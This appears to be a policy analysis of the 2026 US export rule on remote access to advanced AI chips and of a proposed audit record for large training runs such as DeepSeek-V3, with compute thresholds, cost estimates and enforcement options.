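American export law used to treat renting out a chip very differently from shipping one. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its rules did not cover cloud computing services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The November rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super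 Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, 8-bit arithmetic gives:

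1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure is almost the same, at 15,824 (989 × 16). Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758, so the commonly quoted figure of about 760 H100s is right.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H800 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second) | 36,000 | 334 |

The 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 have a combined TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold. A data centre abroad would need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster like that today.

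However, the threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at once, not in total. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without crossing it. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, that cluster could repeat V3's pre-training in 147 days and would take about 15 months to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The rule therefore lengthens a V3-sized project from two months to five, a much smaller obstacle than it poses to a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips.

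The rule adds up capacity across "linked" sites, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by dividing the work among data centres. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites training one model together would probably qualify. But if three rival companies each supplied 700 chips without knowing about the others, none of them would know that the total had passed the limit.

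### What an operator has to know

Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. These checks should expose a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but will be less effective against a shell company that hides its owners.

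The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The bureau will consider applications case by case and is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January.

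The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet a reporting requirement. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they must file monthly.

An operator that complies fully will know who its customer is, who owns the customer, and how much capacity it supplies. The rule's summary includes no duty to record which model the customer trained, how many tokens it used, or whether it started from another company's weights. Nor does it include a duty to keep a hash linking the rented hours to a released file. The rule also removes a classification for AI model weights that the previous administration created to control their export.

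Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt from the licence requirement. But a company that runs one may also develop language models, as ByteDance does. An operator that relies on the exemption for such a customer has to know what the chips are computing, and it can't learn that from the customer's ownership papers.

### A minimum record for a run like V3's

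A useful record would combine the European information about the model with the American information about the customer and the chips. It would also cover cost and lineage, which neither set of rules handles well. The table gives a possible minimum. The auditor could be a firm that the developer hires from an approved list or a specialist that a regulator appoints.

| Field | Who signs | Who checks, and how | Public | Confidential | Claim it supports |
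|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone can hash the released files; the auditor regenerates the starting weights | Hash of the released files | Seed and starting weights | Lineage |
| Earlier models used | Developer | Auditor searches the training data | Names and versions | The data | Lineage |
| Work done at each stage | Developer | Auditor replays random segments | Active parameters, tokens, FLOP | Code and checkpoints | Amount |
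| Chips | Data-centre operator, plus signed reports from the chips | Auditor compares the reports with sales and billing records | Type, number, GPU-hours | Serial numbers | Chip type, amount |
| Place and dates | Data-centre operator | Inspector visits or times the chips' replies | Country and months | Address | Location |
| Computing outside the run | Developer and operator | Auditor compares the total with a chip inventory | One total in GPU-hours | What the experiments were | Amount, cost |
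| Price | Developer's finance director | Accountant examines contracts | Total, hourly rate, items included | Contracts | Cost |
| Commitment to the transcript | Developer | A public log fixes the date | Hash and date | The transcript | Makes the other fields testable |

DeepSeek has already disclosed most of what the public column would require for V3, but not the country, the exact dates or the computing used for experiments. The larger change would be having someone other than DeepSeek sign or check the figures.

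When a developer rents a cluster, the operator's signature is valuable because the operator has its own invoices and may lose its export licence if it lies. But DeepSeek described V3's cluster as its own. If the developer and operator are the same company, the operator's signature adds nothing, and the auditor needs evidence from other sources, such as the chip seller's delivery records, electricity bills, or reports signed by the chips during the run.

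A record with all eight fields could firmly establish the chip type and location. It could also establish the cost, once everyone agreed on which items to include. It could firmly establish a minimum for the amount of computing, but establishing a maximum would require a nearly complete chip inventory. The model's lineage would remain partly uncertain, because a developer could still hide its use of a rival model's reworded answers.

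### What it would cost

Most of the expense comes from storage, replays and people. The estimate below uses 1,000 saved checkpoints, 60 replayed segments and DeepSeek's rental price. It assumes that the developer and the auditor each need one person for a year. Each person costs $240,000, the annual figure that the Congressional Budget Office used for federal employees.

| Item | Cost for a V3-sized run |
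|---|---|
| Hashing and signing the model | Negligible (about ten minutes of computing) |
| Storing 5.4 petabytes of checkpoints | About $100,000 |
| Replaying 60 segments | $320,000 |
| Developer's staff | $240,000 |
| Auditor's staff | $240,000 |
| Total | About $900,000 |

This is a large share, 16%, of the $5.576 million rental value of V3's final run. It is 3% to 5% of the $17 million to $28 million that the run and its experiments may have cost together. The staffing figure is a guess, and nobody has tried replaying a mixture-of-experts model of this size, so the true figure could easily be twice as high.

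Random audits would reduce the cost. Every developer would keep its transcript and publish the hash, and the regulator would then pick one run in ten at random for a full check. The average cost per run would fall to about $400,000, most of it for the developer's own staff. As with tax returns, the possibility of an audit would discourage cheating even in unexamined runs, provided the penalty was large.

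### Objections to mandatory records

Developers may object that the record would expose trade secrets. Data mixtures and training settings are among a laboratory's most valuable assets, and a complete transcript contains both. Hashes and neutral clusters can keep much of this secret, but somebody still has to look at the training data to find another model's answers in it. Competitors could also learn how much a company is investing in research from even a single total for experiments. Developers could give that total only to the regulator, but then the public could not settle arguments like the one over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure.

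The cost is proportionally higher for small developers, because the full record takes a year of somebody's time whatever the size of the model. A company that spends $97,000 retraining a downloaded model would spend several times that on the record. A short form that takes an afternoon to fill in would be enough for such a company. It would contain a hash of the new model, the name and hash of its parent, and an estimate of the added FLOP.

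Open-weight developers give outsiders more to examine than other developers do, which is a fair argument for lighter requirements but not for a full exemption. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan all publish their weights, and the fiercest disputes about compute concern their models. The EU's exemption already removes some of the cases where a record would be most useful. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model also counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, so many modified models will have no record of their own.

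Another worry is that the records would depend on American chipmakers, since foreign buyers may distrust reports signed with Nvidia's keys. Several fields don't need such reports. Invoices, electricity bills and replays would work for a model trained on Huawei chips, although the auditor would need access to similar chips for the replays. A record that accepted only Nvidia's signatures couldn't be used to test Meituan's claim that it trained on Chinese hardware, and might push more buyers towards chips that can't produce signed reports.

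Foreign developers may refuse. The EU can keep a company's paid services off its market, and the US can deny it licences for chips, but neither can do much about a free download or a developer that trains at home on chips it already has. DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can copy, might rather lose European customers than show an American or European auditor its cluster. If a developer refused, investigators could still use forensic methods that need no cooperation, and buyers could treat the developer's figures as unverified. Refusal would not be evidence of guilt, since a company with nothing to hide may have good reasons to keep a foreign government out of its data centre.

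The hardest objection to relying on compute is that if governments care about what a model can do, perhaps their rules should depend on measured capability. DeepSeek-V3 supports this view better than almost any other model. Its scores mostly match or beat those of Llama 3.1 405B, but its training compute is well below the EU's threshold, while Llama's is above it. A regulator that looked only at FLOP would therefore examine Llama and not V3.

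The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. But record-keeping, unlike safety duties, can't wait for capability tests. A developer must decide to save checkpoints on the first day of training, when it knows roughly how much compute it has planned but can only guess at the scores. Capability tests also can't show an export official which chips a company used. It seems sensible to let planned compute determine who keeps a record, and measured capability determine which safety duties apply to the finished model.

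### Who could insist on a record

Four kinds of pressure could produce such records, and they reach different developers.

| Arrangement | Who can insist | Developers it reaches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nobody | Those that gain from openness | The developer chooses what to reveal |
| Conditions of purchase | Governments and large companies that buy AI services | Those that sell to them | Free downloads |
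| Licensing | Governments that control chips or market access | Those that need either | Chips already in place |
| International verification | States that join an agreement | Those in member states | Takes years to negotiate and build |

Voluntary disclosure has produced some information about compute use. DeepSeek published its GPU-hours although no law required it to, but it chose what to include in the total.

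Buyers such as government departments could refuse any model that lacked a signed record, much as Tan and colleagues' "promotion gate" would quarantine unsigned files. This needs no new law and would reward developers that keep good records. It would have little effect on models that people download for free, unless hosting companies such as Hugging Face also displayed whether a record existed and who had checked it.

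Licensing would give regulators the most direct access to the facts in dispute. Under the November rule, the bureau will review applications case by case, so it could make a licence depend on the customer committing to its training transcript and giving the operator a hash of the finished weights. That would add the missing link between rented chips and a released model, at the point when the regulator has the most leverage over the customer. The tracking measures in the US defence bill could also supply the location field. But a licence covers only computing that a company seeks permission for. It would not have covered a cluster that DeepSeek already owned in China, and a condition that seemed too intrusive would give Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei.

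An international agreement could reach that cluster if China joined. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could verify many agreements about AI without speculative advances in technology, even if they distrusted one another as much as parties to past arms control agreements did. However, the large data centres where frontier training happens would need substantial new equipment, and several of the necessary devices exist only as designs.

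The four arrangements could share one format. If a European regulator, an American licensing official and a bank buying an AI service all accepted the same record, a developer would have to produce it only once, and a single false entry would put the developer at risk of fines and of losing chips and customers. Developers could start by publishing a dated hash of a run's transcript, which costs almost nothing.
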